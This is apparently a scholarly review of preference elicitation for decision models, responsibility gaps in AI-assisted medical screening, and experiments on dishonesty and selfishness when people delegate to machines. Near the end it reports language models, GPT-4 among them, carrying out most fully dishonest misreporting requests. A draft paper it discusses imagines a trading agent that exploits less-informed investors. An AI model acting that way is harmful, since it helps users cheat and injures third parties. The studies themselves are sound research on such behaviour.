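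A weighted sum can't represent these rules exactly, because it always counts a second child as much as the first. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a preference model that first learns how the person transforms each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none", and then combines the results into a choice.

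They tested the two-step model on a simulated decision-maker who gave one point for gaining more years of life, one for having dependents and one for having waited more than six years, with some random error. The model recovered these rules and predicted 76% of new answers. Logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum method, missed both thresholds but predicted 74%. With real answers from Boerstler and colleagues' participants, both methods scored 90% in one study, and in the other the two-step model scored 90% and logistic regression 89%.

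Accuracy alone gives almost no reason to prefer the model that follows the person's rules. The difference matters in cases outside the usual range. In the smaller of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, no patient had more than two dependents. If a patient had six, a weighted sum could let the extra dependents outweigh many years of life for another patient, whereas a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would decide by the years of life.

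### Questions that build on earlier answers

Active learning bases each question on earlier answers, so unstable preferences or a wrong formula can mislead it. Keswani and colleagues measured this effect in their 2024 simulations, with 50 simulated people in each condition and up to 50 questions per person. They compared two active learning methods with drawing pairs at random. One method asked about the pair closest to the current estimate of the person's tipping point. The other, a Bayesian method, asked about the pair whose answer was expected to best narrow down the models that were still plausible.

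In one condition, the simulated people switched to entirely new preferences partway through. When patients had five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within about 20 more questions. With ten features, neither active method did better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes they did worse, because their early questions had refined estimates of preferences that the person no longer held. The advantage over random questions also shrank when people used information that the model lacked, or when the importance of one feature often depended on another.

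The Bayesian method still did better than random questions after as few as 20 comparisons when a person's weights stayed the same but their answers were noisy, mostly on close calls. It had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. An analyst can't tell from a single session whether inconsistent answers come from noise or from changing weights. Repeating some questions on another day would help, but it would use up some of the time that active learning saves.

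### Preferences that the questions help to make

Research on decision-making also casts doubt on the assumption that a person has a preference, however changeable, before anyone asks about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a line of work, including Slovic (1995), according to which people construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than carrying a complete ranking of options in their heads. This would explain why people sometimes choose one option but give a higher rating to the one they rejected, and why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

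On this view, the analyst helps to make the weights. A screen can describe the same classifier as missing 2 cancers in every 10 or as catching 8, and the first description may bring to mind the patients who die when the second does not. The head might answer differently depending on the screen, and neither set of answers would be the "real" preference. People may also answer differently just because they know that a model is learning from them.

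*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes deliberately influencing how people state their preferences. An algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn their judgements into choices, and people may not follow it. In the experiments, training participants in the assumed rule moved their stated preferences towards it, and so did changing only the wording of the question. This reduces the mismatch between people and algorithm, which is the paper's stated aim, but a close match then no longer shows that the model has learned what the person thinks, because the person may have learned to answer by the assumed rule.

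A preference that somebody constructs during questioning can still have value. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature as they talked, two of them when the interviewer asked why dependents should or shouldn't count. If the head still endorsed the weights after questions like that, they would be easier to defend to a patient than a first reaction, even though the analyst's questions had helped to produce them. The analyst's influence is more worrying when it comes from something the head would consider irrelevant, such as the order of the questions.

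Ghafouri and colleagues also describe "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no view. They studied ratings of chatbot replies, which developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical material, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency and sorted them by judgement, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are. Better questions may help someone who is constructing a preference, but a model can't learn a preference from someone who has no view.

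### What a test of fidelity can show

The usual test is to hold back some of a person's answers while the model learns, then count how many of them it predicts. That score should be compared with how often people repeat their own answers and how well simple guessing does. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports both. In the study, 1,052 US adults took a survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. A language model given a transcript of each person's two-hour interview and their answers to other survey questions predicted 72.8%. That is more than nine-tenths of the repeat rate, but guessing the most common answer for everybody scored 59.3%, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

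A preference model can match the head's answers almost as often as the head repeats them, yet still contradict many answers that the head gives consistently. Suppose the head answers 100 comparisons on Monday and the same 100 on Friday, and 85 answers stay the same. A model that learned from other questions matches 83 of Monday's answers. If all 83 are among the answers that stayed the same, the model contradicts only two of those 85. But if the 83 include all 15 answers that the head changed by Friday, they include only 68 of the 85, and the model contradicts the other 17.

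Neither version shows which answers the head would stand by. On each of the 15 questions where the head's answer changed, the model's choice matches only one of the two answers, and only the head can say, after comparing them, which was the mistake. The head might also take back some of the 85 unchanged answers after seeing what they imply for patients.

Repeat agreement isn't a strict upper limit on the model's agreement with the head either. If the head gives their usual answer to each question 92% of the time, two rounds of their answers will match only about 85% of the time. A model that always gave the usual answer would match 92% of the head's answers, so a model at 83% would have room to improve by 9 points instead of about 2.

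Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other checks on the answers, such as rewording a question, changing the order of the options, or asking about related cases. These can expose preferences that depend on presentation, but someone who consistently misreads a question will pass them all. If the head thinks a false alarm means a second scan, when in this programme it often means a biopsy, the head's answers could be entirely consistent and still give the wrong weights.

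High agreement on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Park and colleagues' participants also played economic games for real money, including one where they decided how much to share with a stranger. The simulations that did best on the survey predicted these choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

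A test of the head's weights should therefore include cases unlike the original comparisons. The most useful cases are those where two models that fit the head's answers equally well recommend different options. For example, a rule to catch at least 90% of cancers can recommend a different option from the learned weights in a region where tumours are harder to detect. The analyst could describe such a region and ask the head to choose before showing them what either model recommends. If the head insists on catching 90% there too, the weights are wrong, however well they predicted the earlier answers.

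## Is the person still responsible for what the model does?

If the head insists on catching 90% of cancers everywhere, the learned weights misrepresent the head's preferences, so the head has no reason to defend the weights to the patient. But the head still installed them. If the weights are right, the head might instead say, "I decided nothing about this particular patient, and I couldn't have known what the model would do." In the best-known argument about responsibility for learning machines, that excuse applies to everyone involved.

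### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. Such control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this condition well. The manual describes what a machine will do, so the operator can predict and control its behaviour. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

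No manual can describe behaviour that a machine will learn after it leaves the factory. Matthias lists several ways makers lose control. Nobody can see what a neural network has or hasn't learned, so people can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error during use has to make mistakes to improve, and it keeps changing after every test. A software agent may also do damage far from its makers, long before they hear about it. The operator can't predict any of this better than the makers can.

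Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for a growing class of harms, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He calls this the responsibility gap. He doesn't expect societies to close the gap by giving up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for programs simple enough for people to verify.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* gives a more exact version of the central premise, that a human is responsible for what an AI does if and only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. A lot depends on how much control and prediction is sufficient, since nobody can fully predict a human assistant either.

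### A machine that learned from the head

Matthias gives an example close to the screening programme. A system learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, but it therefore raises more false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial and emotional trouble. Matthias argues that the programmer is not responsible for these false alarms if everyone knows the machine's limits beforehand, because the programmer rightly shifted the errors to where they do less damage.

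The machine learned what cancer cells look like, but the programmer decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed cancer. The programmer knew roughly what would follow and had a good reason, which justifies the decision but doesn't mean the programmer lacked control over it. A patient who suffered a false alarm could ask the programmer to defend the trade-off.

In the screening programme, an algorithm learns the trade-off as well. Matthias observes that as designers lose influence over a learning machine, its surroundings gain it. Another of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. The preference model adapts to the head's answers, so the head gains some of the influence a programmer would have had. But people can influence something without knowing it, so influence is not the same as control. A head who thinks the comparisons are a practice exercise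 still influences the weights, much as office workers influence the lift.

Whether the head also has control depends on the kind of model. Matthias sees no great problem with older programs that store their knowledge as readable rules, because people can inspect and correct them. The same is true of the head's two weights, which stay fixed until somebody changes them. If the programme instead used a neural network that kept updating itself on the head's latest decisions, nobody could read the model, last month's tests would have been run on a different version of it, and Matthias's argument would apply almost in full.

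Matthias also denies that statistical knowledge settles who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, a particular lift may still leave an executive waiting for half an hour. But statistical knowledge seems to be the relevant kind for a trade-off between errors. If the threshold is 20%, the head can work out that of every 100 patients with a 10% risk, all will go home and about 10 will have cancer. The head can't tell which ten, but that would also be true if the head had chosen the threshold without an algorithm.

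### The case for holding the head responsible

If the weights faithfully represent the head's preferences, the model's choices are attributable to the head, and so is the decision to use the model. In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter treats using such systems as a form of delegation and traces attributability to the people who delegate.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) questions whether "delegation" is always the right word. When a manager delegates a task, the colleague who accepts it takes on responsibility for carrying it out. Pressing a machine's start button is arguably closer to activation, because there is nobody to accept the task. If so, the head is in a worse position than the manager, with no delegate to share the responsibility.

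The head might still plead ignorance of what happened on the day. Philosophers often answer such pleas by tracing the harm back to an earlier decision. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer, but he chose to start drinking. Tracing works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that followed, though not necessarily the particular victim. The head was free to reject the diagnostic model and knew that every candidate misses some cancers, so missed cancers of the expected sort trace back to the decision to install the model. A completely different kind of harm might not, such as one caused by a hidden software fault that made the programme install whichever candidate came first alphabetically.

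The responsibility that Goetze compares to a parent's doesn't depend on control or foresight. Goetze calls its basis "moral entanglement" on the Blog of the APA, and argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that it binds computing professionals even when they are not to blame for the harm. If this applies to the head, the patient has someone who must explain and help put things right, but who isn't necessarily to blame.

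A more ambitious proposal, which Champagne and Tonkens made for autonomous weapons, is that a person could accept liability in advance for whatever a system does. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* finds that this may have limited effect, even if the aim is only to make someone answerable. The screening case suggests why. The head could settle who apologises or who pays by signing a declaration, but would still have no reason to give for a weight they had never considered.

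### The case for letting the head off

The head compared the error rates of imaginary classifiers and never saw a patient, so nobody weighed this patient's case. That alone is a weak defence, because every general policy covers people its makers never considered. The head has a stronger defence if they never thought about the 20% threshold either. A legislator who votes for a speed limit has at least thought about the limit, but the head may only have answered twenty narrower questions from which an algorithm inferred the threshold. This defence no longer applies once the head has read the threshold and approved it.

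The head may also fail to recognise the reason behind a choice, especially in an unfamiliar case. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) discusses this problem for avatars, AI systems trained to speak or act as a particular person. It cites Paula Sweeney's argument that nobody really knows whether an avatar will decide as the person would in a new context, yet the person bears the consequences. Constantinescu adds that to get a better result, such as fluent speech in a foreign language, the person has to give up control over the process, including the choice of words. This can create a "proxy gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the avatar does.

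Constantinescu would still hold the person responsible if four conditions are met: the person understands how the technology shapes what the avatar does, the developers have trained the avatar on that person's own data and values, the person can veto its actions, and using it gives the person more control over the outcome than they would have without it. The head in the original example fails the first condition until the analyst explains the elicitation.

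Another objection is that a weight fitted to someone's answers is not a judgement. The weight of 0.8 summarises how the head answered, but the head can revise a judgement when given a good reason. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make this ability to respond to reasons part of their account of control. As Rubel and colleagues summarise it, the action must come from the agent's own responsiveness to reasons, so that strong reasons against acting would change what the agent does.

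The learned weights come from the head but do not respond to reasons. Suppose the hospital starts following up positive scans with a blood test instead of a biopsy, so a false alarm harms patients much less. The head would immediately want to accept more false alarms, but the model will keep the old threshold until somebody changes it. This is a good reason not to treat each output as the head's judgement. The head can still suspend the model, though, so once the head knows about the blood test, or should know, keeping the old threshold is the head's own decision.

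### Four cases

How far each side is right depends on whether the model was faithful and on what the head could have found out. In each case below, the programme sends home a patient who has cancer.

The head has read and considered the weights and agrees that a missed cancer is as bad as four false alarms. The patient's estimated risk was 10%, below the 20% threshold.

**Hidden age weight.** The comparison screens gave separate error rates for patients under and over 75. Without noticing, the head consistently answered as if a missed cancer in an older patient were half as bad as one in a younger patient, so the threshold for older patients is about 33%. The model would predict the head's choices in new cases very well, but the head would be ashamed to see this weight written down. The patient was 80 and had a risk of 25%, which would have led to a follow-up for a 60-year-old.

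A coding mistake swapped the two weights, so one false alarm counted as much as four missed cancers and the threshold became 80%. The patient's risk was 60%, below the threshold. The analyst gave the threshold in a one-page report, but the head never opened it.

The programme represented the head's preferences with an uninterpretable neural network because no simpler model came close to matching the head's answers. The analyst tested the network thoroughly, including on unfamiliar cases, but it later misrepresented the head's preferences in a combination of circumstances that nobody had reason to test.

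None of the philosophers discussed these cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their views.

| View | Agreed weights | Hidden age weight | Swapped weights | Unreadable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The trade-off is the head's | Disputed | The trade-off is not the head's, but the neglect is | Only the choice to use the network is the head's |
| Answerability (Smith) | The head must defend the weights | The head must answer for a weight they can't defend | The head must answer for not checking | The head must answer for relying on the network |
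| Control and knowledge (Matthias) | Responsible | Responsible if the head could have read the weight | Responsible | Nobody is responsible |
| Tracing | Responsible | Responsible if reasonable care included reading the weight | Responsible | Responsible only if this kind of error was foreseeable |
| Constantinescu's conditions | Responsible if all four hold | Responsible only if the head understood the model and could veto it | Not responsible for the output | Not responsible for the output |
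| Moral entanglement (Goetze) | Explain the policy | Explain, apologise and correct the weight | Explain, apologise and correct the mistake | Explain, apologise and replace the network |

With the agreed weights, the head can be held responsible on every view, but that does not make the head blameworthy. If four to one is a reasonable trade-off, the head can justify it, and a patient who disagrees is disputing the policy.

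Theories of attributability differ on whether the hidden age weight is attributable to the head. If an action is attributable to a person only when it shows where they stand on questions of value, the head can object that they oppose treating older patients this way. Shoemaker's example of a mother who can't stop caring about her murderous son suggests that an attitude can belong to someone who doesn't endorse it. Smith would expect the head to answer for the weight regardless, because the head's responses probably reflect an unnoticed judgement about whose cancers matter. That seems right, because the algorithm copied a pattern that was already there. If the head had made the same choices without a model, the same patients would have lost out. The model at least turns the pattern into a number that someone can notice.

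On Constantinescu's account, a person is not responsible when the technology fails to do what it should, which seems to excuse the head in the case of the swapped weights. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is harsher about a similar case, in which an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle whose actions she can neither control nor predict with any precision. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs holds her responsible because she failed to take reasonable care. The head was careless in the same way by not opening the report.

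These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Constantinescu compares the user of an avatar with a pilot, who isn't to blame when an autopilot fails but may be to blame for switching it on in conditions where they know it makes mistakes. Similarly, the head must answer for installing a model without reading one page about it, but need not defend the view that false alarms are worse than missed cancers, because they never held it. The analyst must answer for the coding mistake.

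Matthias's gap is most plausible in the case of the unreadable network, but only because of how that case is set up. Opacity alone would not excuse the head, because someone who knows that nobody can read the network also knows that it may misrepresent them somewhere. If two readable weights would have worked nearly as well, the head would have to explain why they chose the network. It becomes hard to say what anyone did wrong only if there was no good alternative and the testing was thorough.

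### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Königs draws a general rule from the engineer example, the "plausibility constraint", which says that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm does not come from carelessness or malice. Those who believe in such gaps must therefore describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks they haven't. The unreadable network may not be an example either, because a careful engineer whose bridge collapses for an unforeseeable reason is also blameless.

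Simpson and Müller use bridges to argue that such cases are nothing new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Society can excuse the builder of a collapsed bridge because it has standards of reasonable care for bridges, but whether people can set similar standards for AI is an open question. This is a practical problem for preference models, because an analyst has to decide how many questions to repeat and which unfamiliar cases to test before a failure counts as bad luck.

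Königs also doubts that gaps would do much harm. One worry is that people who can't justly be blamed will stop taking care, but under the plausibility constraint careless people remain blameworthy. It might even be fair to make blameless people pay for damage they caused. Another worry is Robert Sparrow's argument, made about autonomous weapons, that killing people without anyone being responsible disrespects them. Königs answers that we can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead, and he extends this answer to civilian systems. The answer is less convincing for a patient who wants to know why the programme sent them home, because a gesture of respect would not explain the decision.

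Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument. Either responsibility traces back to a human, in which case there is no gap, or no human or machine is a fitting target for blame, in which case the demand to blame someone is a mistake and nothing is missing. Tigard also considers moral responsibility flexible enough to include some machines. The argument may show that the patient is wrong to insist on blaming someone, but a patient with nobody to blame can still reasonably ask how the programme came to use the model.

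In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne objects to Königs's relaxed attitude toward responsibility gaps, arguing that a gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated that someone might define gaps as problematic, and wrote that his claim would then become that there are no gaps. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what "responsibility gap" means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

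Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already divided the problem into four gaps. They think Matthias described only the culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain a decision to a public forum, often because programmers and data analysts, whose work the public never sees, now exercise the real discretion. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

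This division helps with the unreadable network. Even if nobody is culpable for its error, the programme can still explain to the patient why it used a network and how it tested it. Learning a decision-maker's preferences can also narrow one gap while widening another. It gives the head an explicit trade-off to discuss with patients, which helps moral accountability. But it also lets the analyst choose which errors the questions cover, and a health ministry that asks only about the weights might never learn of that choice.

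Kiener (2025) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many agents are responsible for the harm an AI causes. With the swapped weights, both the head and the analyst clearly bear some responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective. Both could be true of the same hospital, if five people are each partly responsible for harm to a patient and each sends the patient to the next person.

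*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with older artificial agents, including the Golem and the bronze giant Talos. It concludes that the ethical risk comes from displacing human responsibility, not from machine autonomy, and places responsibility with people and institutions. On this view, "the algorithm chose it" is not a complete answer to a patient, but it remains unclear which person should give the patient a better answer.

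### Handing over a tragic choice

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Many moral choices are tragic, in the sense that two obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel they have failed the other patient. People cope by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result.

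Each strategy has drawbacks. Delegation can move the distress to another person, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Taking responsibility exposes people to unfair blame for choices that had no good option. Danaher argues that delegating tragic choices to autonomous machines can sometimes do less psychological and moral harm than delegating them to humans, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for some of the results.

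A model of the head's preferences offers little of this relief. The head has to face the conflict between missed cancers and false alarms twenty times during the elicitation, and the more faithful the model is, the more directly each missed cancer follows from those answers. Tossing a coin, which Danaher counts as a form of delegation, would relieve the head more. The head could also deceive themselves, because a weight of 0.8 looks like a measurement and makes it easy to forget the patients harmed by the trade-off.

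The head who agreed to the weights could still be blamed unfairly, as Danaher warns. Any threshold that spares healthy people from follow-ups will miss some cancers, so one missed cancer does not show that the head chose badly.

### When the model's choices feel like one's own

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an undated draft by an anonymous author, predicts that when a model fits its user well, the user will feel close to what it does. It calls this "proxy agency", a state in which a person experiences an AI system's actions as continuous with their own will because the system reliably does what they intend. The excuse "the algorithm chose it" instead assumes that people feel distant from a model's actions.

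In the draft's example, an investor has a trading agent trained on three years of her transactions. Its trades look familiar, so she approves its strategies and overrides none. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less informed investors. She may see these trades, but they look like her own competent strategy, so she doesn't examine them as closely as she would a stranger's.

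The proposed mechanism is "semantic fluency", or how easily an output fits what a person already intended. Earlier psychological experiments found that people feel more in control of an action when something has made it easier to select. The draft extends this finding to an AI's choices. A good fit would preserve the user's feeling of authorship even as their actual control declined, and would raise the threshold at which they start to question an action. The draft calls this raised threshold a "moral shield".

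This differs from the responsibility gap, which concerns whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility. A person can feel like the author of an action they did not control, or feel no connection to one for which they are clearly responsible. It also differs from agency laundering, because the person isn't using the model to avoid blame and may sincerely claim its choices as their own.

The draft offers no new data, only predictions, such as that users of a personalised system will be slow to override it when it drifts towards harmful behaviour. An experiment that Constantinescu describes supports only part of the theory. Participants experienced a humanoid robot's body as if it were their own. When the robot insulted someone in their voice, without any input from them, they felt guilty and wanted to apologise. This suggests that people can feel responsible for actions they did not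 control. But the robot matched the participants' body and voice, not their values, and the feeling of ownership made them notice the wrong instead of overlooking it. That result is consistent with the draft, which expects people to notice obvious harm. The experiment doesn't test whether they would overlook subtle harm.

If the theory is right, a decision-maker can't check a preference model just by asking whether its choices feel like their own. The head with the hidden age weight could review a hundred of the model's choices and find them all familiar, because they would have made the same ones. The head would be more likely to notice the problem by comparing the thresholds for patients under 75 (20%) and over 75 (33%), or when a colleague asks why they differ.

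## How people choose when a model learns from them or acts for them

A decision-maker who knows that a model is learning from their answers may answer differently. The head of screening might take more care than usual, because the answers will affect thousands of patients, or less, because they will affect any particular patient only through an algorithm. Behavioural researchers have looked for both effects in games played for small sums of money. In these games, a participant can cheat, take money from a stranger or turn down an unfair offer, and a machine then acts on what the participant has told or taught it.

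### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a die-roll task. Participants see a die roll in private, report the result, and earn one US cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents and someone who always reports a six earns 60. Hundreds of studies have used the task, and it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport.

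In the first study, 597 people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. One group wrote rules for the machine, stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. Another group chose one of three sets of training examples, in which the reports always matched the rolls, sometimes exceeded them, or were always six. A third group set the machine's goal on a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead, and the figures for machines cover only the people who used one.

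| How participants acted | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, since most people want to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way. Someone who writes "if the roll is a one, report a six" has spelled out the lie and feels most of that discomfort, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine came up with the false report. They have plausible deniability because they never explicitly asked for a lie. They probably still know what they will get. When the researchers showed the three training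 sets to a separate group, the most common prediction of how a machine trained on each set would behave was correct.

Deniability does not fully explain the cheating, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote rules. This surprised the researchers, since a written rule leaves its author little to deny. Having a machine make the report seems to make cheating easier even for people who have to spell it out. The researchers had also predicted that more people would hand over the task when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so with either kind of instruction. So there is no sign that people sought out deniability, though they took advantage of it when they had it. Questions at the end about participants' moral emotions gave no clear picture either, so the evidence for the mechanism is mostly the pattern of cheating.

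Another possible explanation for that pattern is that people took a dial marked "maximize profit", or a ready-made training set full of sixes, as a sign that the researchers allowed cheating, whereas a blank rule gave no such sign. Köbis and colleagues got similar results after relabelling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still present profit as a legitimate aim. People who picked one of the dial's five middle settings may also simply have been unsure what it did, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

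Suppose the hospital is short of biopsy appointments and the head wants fewer follow-ups. If the head wrote a 40% risk threshold into the programme's policy, a colleague would probably ask for a justification. The head could get much the same result without stating a threshold, by telling a vendor to "prioritise efficiency" or by training the preference model on the records of a clinic that rarely calls patients back.

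The head could also pick a suitable model from the shortlist. In a supplementary study, participants chose a human or machine agent after seeing the agent's past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### Agents that can refuse

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own description, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine. In a further experiment, a tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average,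 they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

The agents' behavior differed much more than the requests did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax game, although they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also complied with most such requests. The most effective remedy at the time was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are no guide to current models.

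The human agents' refusals matter more here because they acted as a check on the delegator. If the head told a junior doctor to send more patients home, the doctor might object, or at least ask why. A preference model that consists of two weights can do neither, however good language models become.

Acting through a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which delegation to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour in a collective-risk dilemma, a game where everyone in a group may lose out unless the members together contribute enough. People who have to set a policy in advance may be less tempted to let others pay in the next round. Participants in the die-roll task have no such shared interest.

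### One trainer among many

In the die-roll studies, people instructed a machine or picked examples for it. Preference models usually learn from a person's own choices, as in an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022). Pivotality is how far one person's choices determine what a trained model does. Someone who supplies all the training data is fully pivotal, while someone who supplies 1% of it hardly affects the result.

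The experiment used dictator games, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money each player gets and the other player has no say. Both players first earned the money by doing the same tedious tasks, so neither had a better claim to it. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing it. In each choice, the option the researchers call selfish gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. A standard machine learning algorithm learned from these choices, predicted which of two new options the dictator would pick, and made that 31st choice. The players received the money from the algorithm's choice and from one of the dictator's 30 choices, drawn at random. The dictators knew all this before they started.

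The four groups differed in who else trained the algorithm and whose money its decisions affected. In some games the selfish option was better for both players, so the last column of the table covers only games in which one player's gain was the other's loss.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose money it decided | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
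| The dictator alone | The dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator and one other | Both dictators' pairs | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 others | The dictator's own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| The dictator alone | A different pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

Both groups that shared the training were significantly more selfish than the sole trainers. Sharing with one other trainer increased selfishness almost as much as sharing with 99, so selfishness did not rise in proportion to the influence that people lost. The dictators who shared with one other trainer also had some influence over a second pair, which could have made them more careful.

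The last group in the table tests another explanation. A dictator who trains the algorithm alone affects their own income twice, once through the choice itself and again through what the algorithm learns from it. With 99 other trainers, the second effect almost disappears, along with most of the responsibility for what the algorithm does. Those dictators might therefore have taken more money straight away to make up for their lost influence over the 31st payment. The dictators in the last group had no influence over their own 31st payment, but they alone determined what the algorithm did to two strangers. If this incentive had driven the selfishness, the last group should have behaved like the one with 99 other trainers. Instead, it behaved like the sole trainers who decided for themselves, which suggests that responsibility made the difference.

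The groups are small, though, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups behaved alike. Based on the reported standard errors, the true difference between the two groups of sole trainers could be anywhere from about 7 points in one direction to 8 in the other, so incentives could still matter nearly as much as responsibility appears to. A better test of responsibility compares the last group with the dictators who had 99 co-trainers, since people in neither group had much influence over their own 31st payment. That difference is about 8 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 16, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

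Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) again attribute the effect to reduced responsibility and reject incentives as the cause in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, the version of the study published in the *European Economic Review*.

The working paper also estimates the weight that dictators put on the other player's money. When the dictator has more than the other player, the formula is

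value = (1 − β) × (dictator's money) + β × (other player's money)

A β of 0 means that the dictator cares only about their own money, and a β of 0.5 means that they care equally about both players' money. A dictator will give up one point if the other player gains more than (1 − β)/β points. For sole trainers who decided for their own pair, β was 0.394, so the other player had to gain about 1.5 points. For dictators who shared the training with 99 others, β was 0.253, so the other player had to gain about 3 points, roughly twice as much. This trade-off is similar to the one the head makes in weighting missed cancers against false alarms.

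### When the trainer might suffer the harm

Telling dictators whom their training would affect, which might help if responsibility restrains people, had no significant effect on their choices in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, a companion study by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022). Dictators who were told that their choices would also help to train an algorithm for a pair of future players made the selfish choice 71.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the sole trainers, who were the baseline in both studies. Another group, who would also receive a later payment equal to half of what the future dictator got from the algorithm, made the selfish choice 73.0% of the time, which is also not significantly different from the baseline.

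A further 31 dictators had a 50% chance of this later payment being based on the future receiver's share instead of the future dictator's. Selfish choices fell to 58.7%, and these dictators took about 41% longer per decision than those whose payment was certain to be based on the future dictator's share. So the dictators took account of harm to future players only when they might suffer it themselves.

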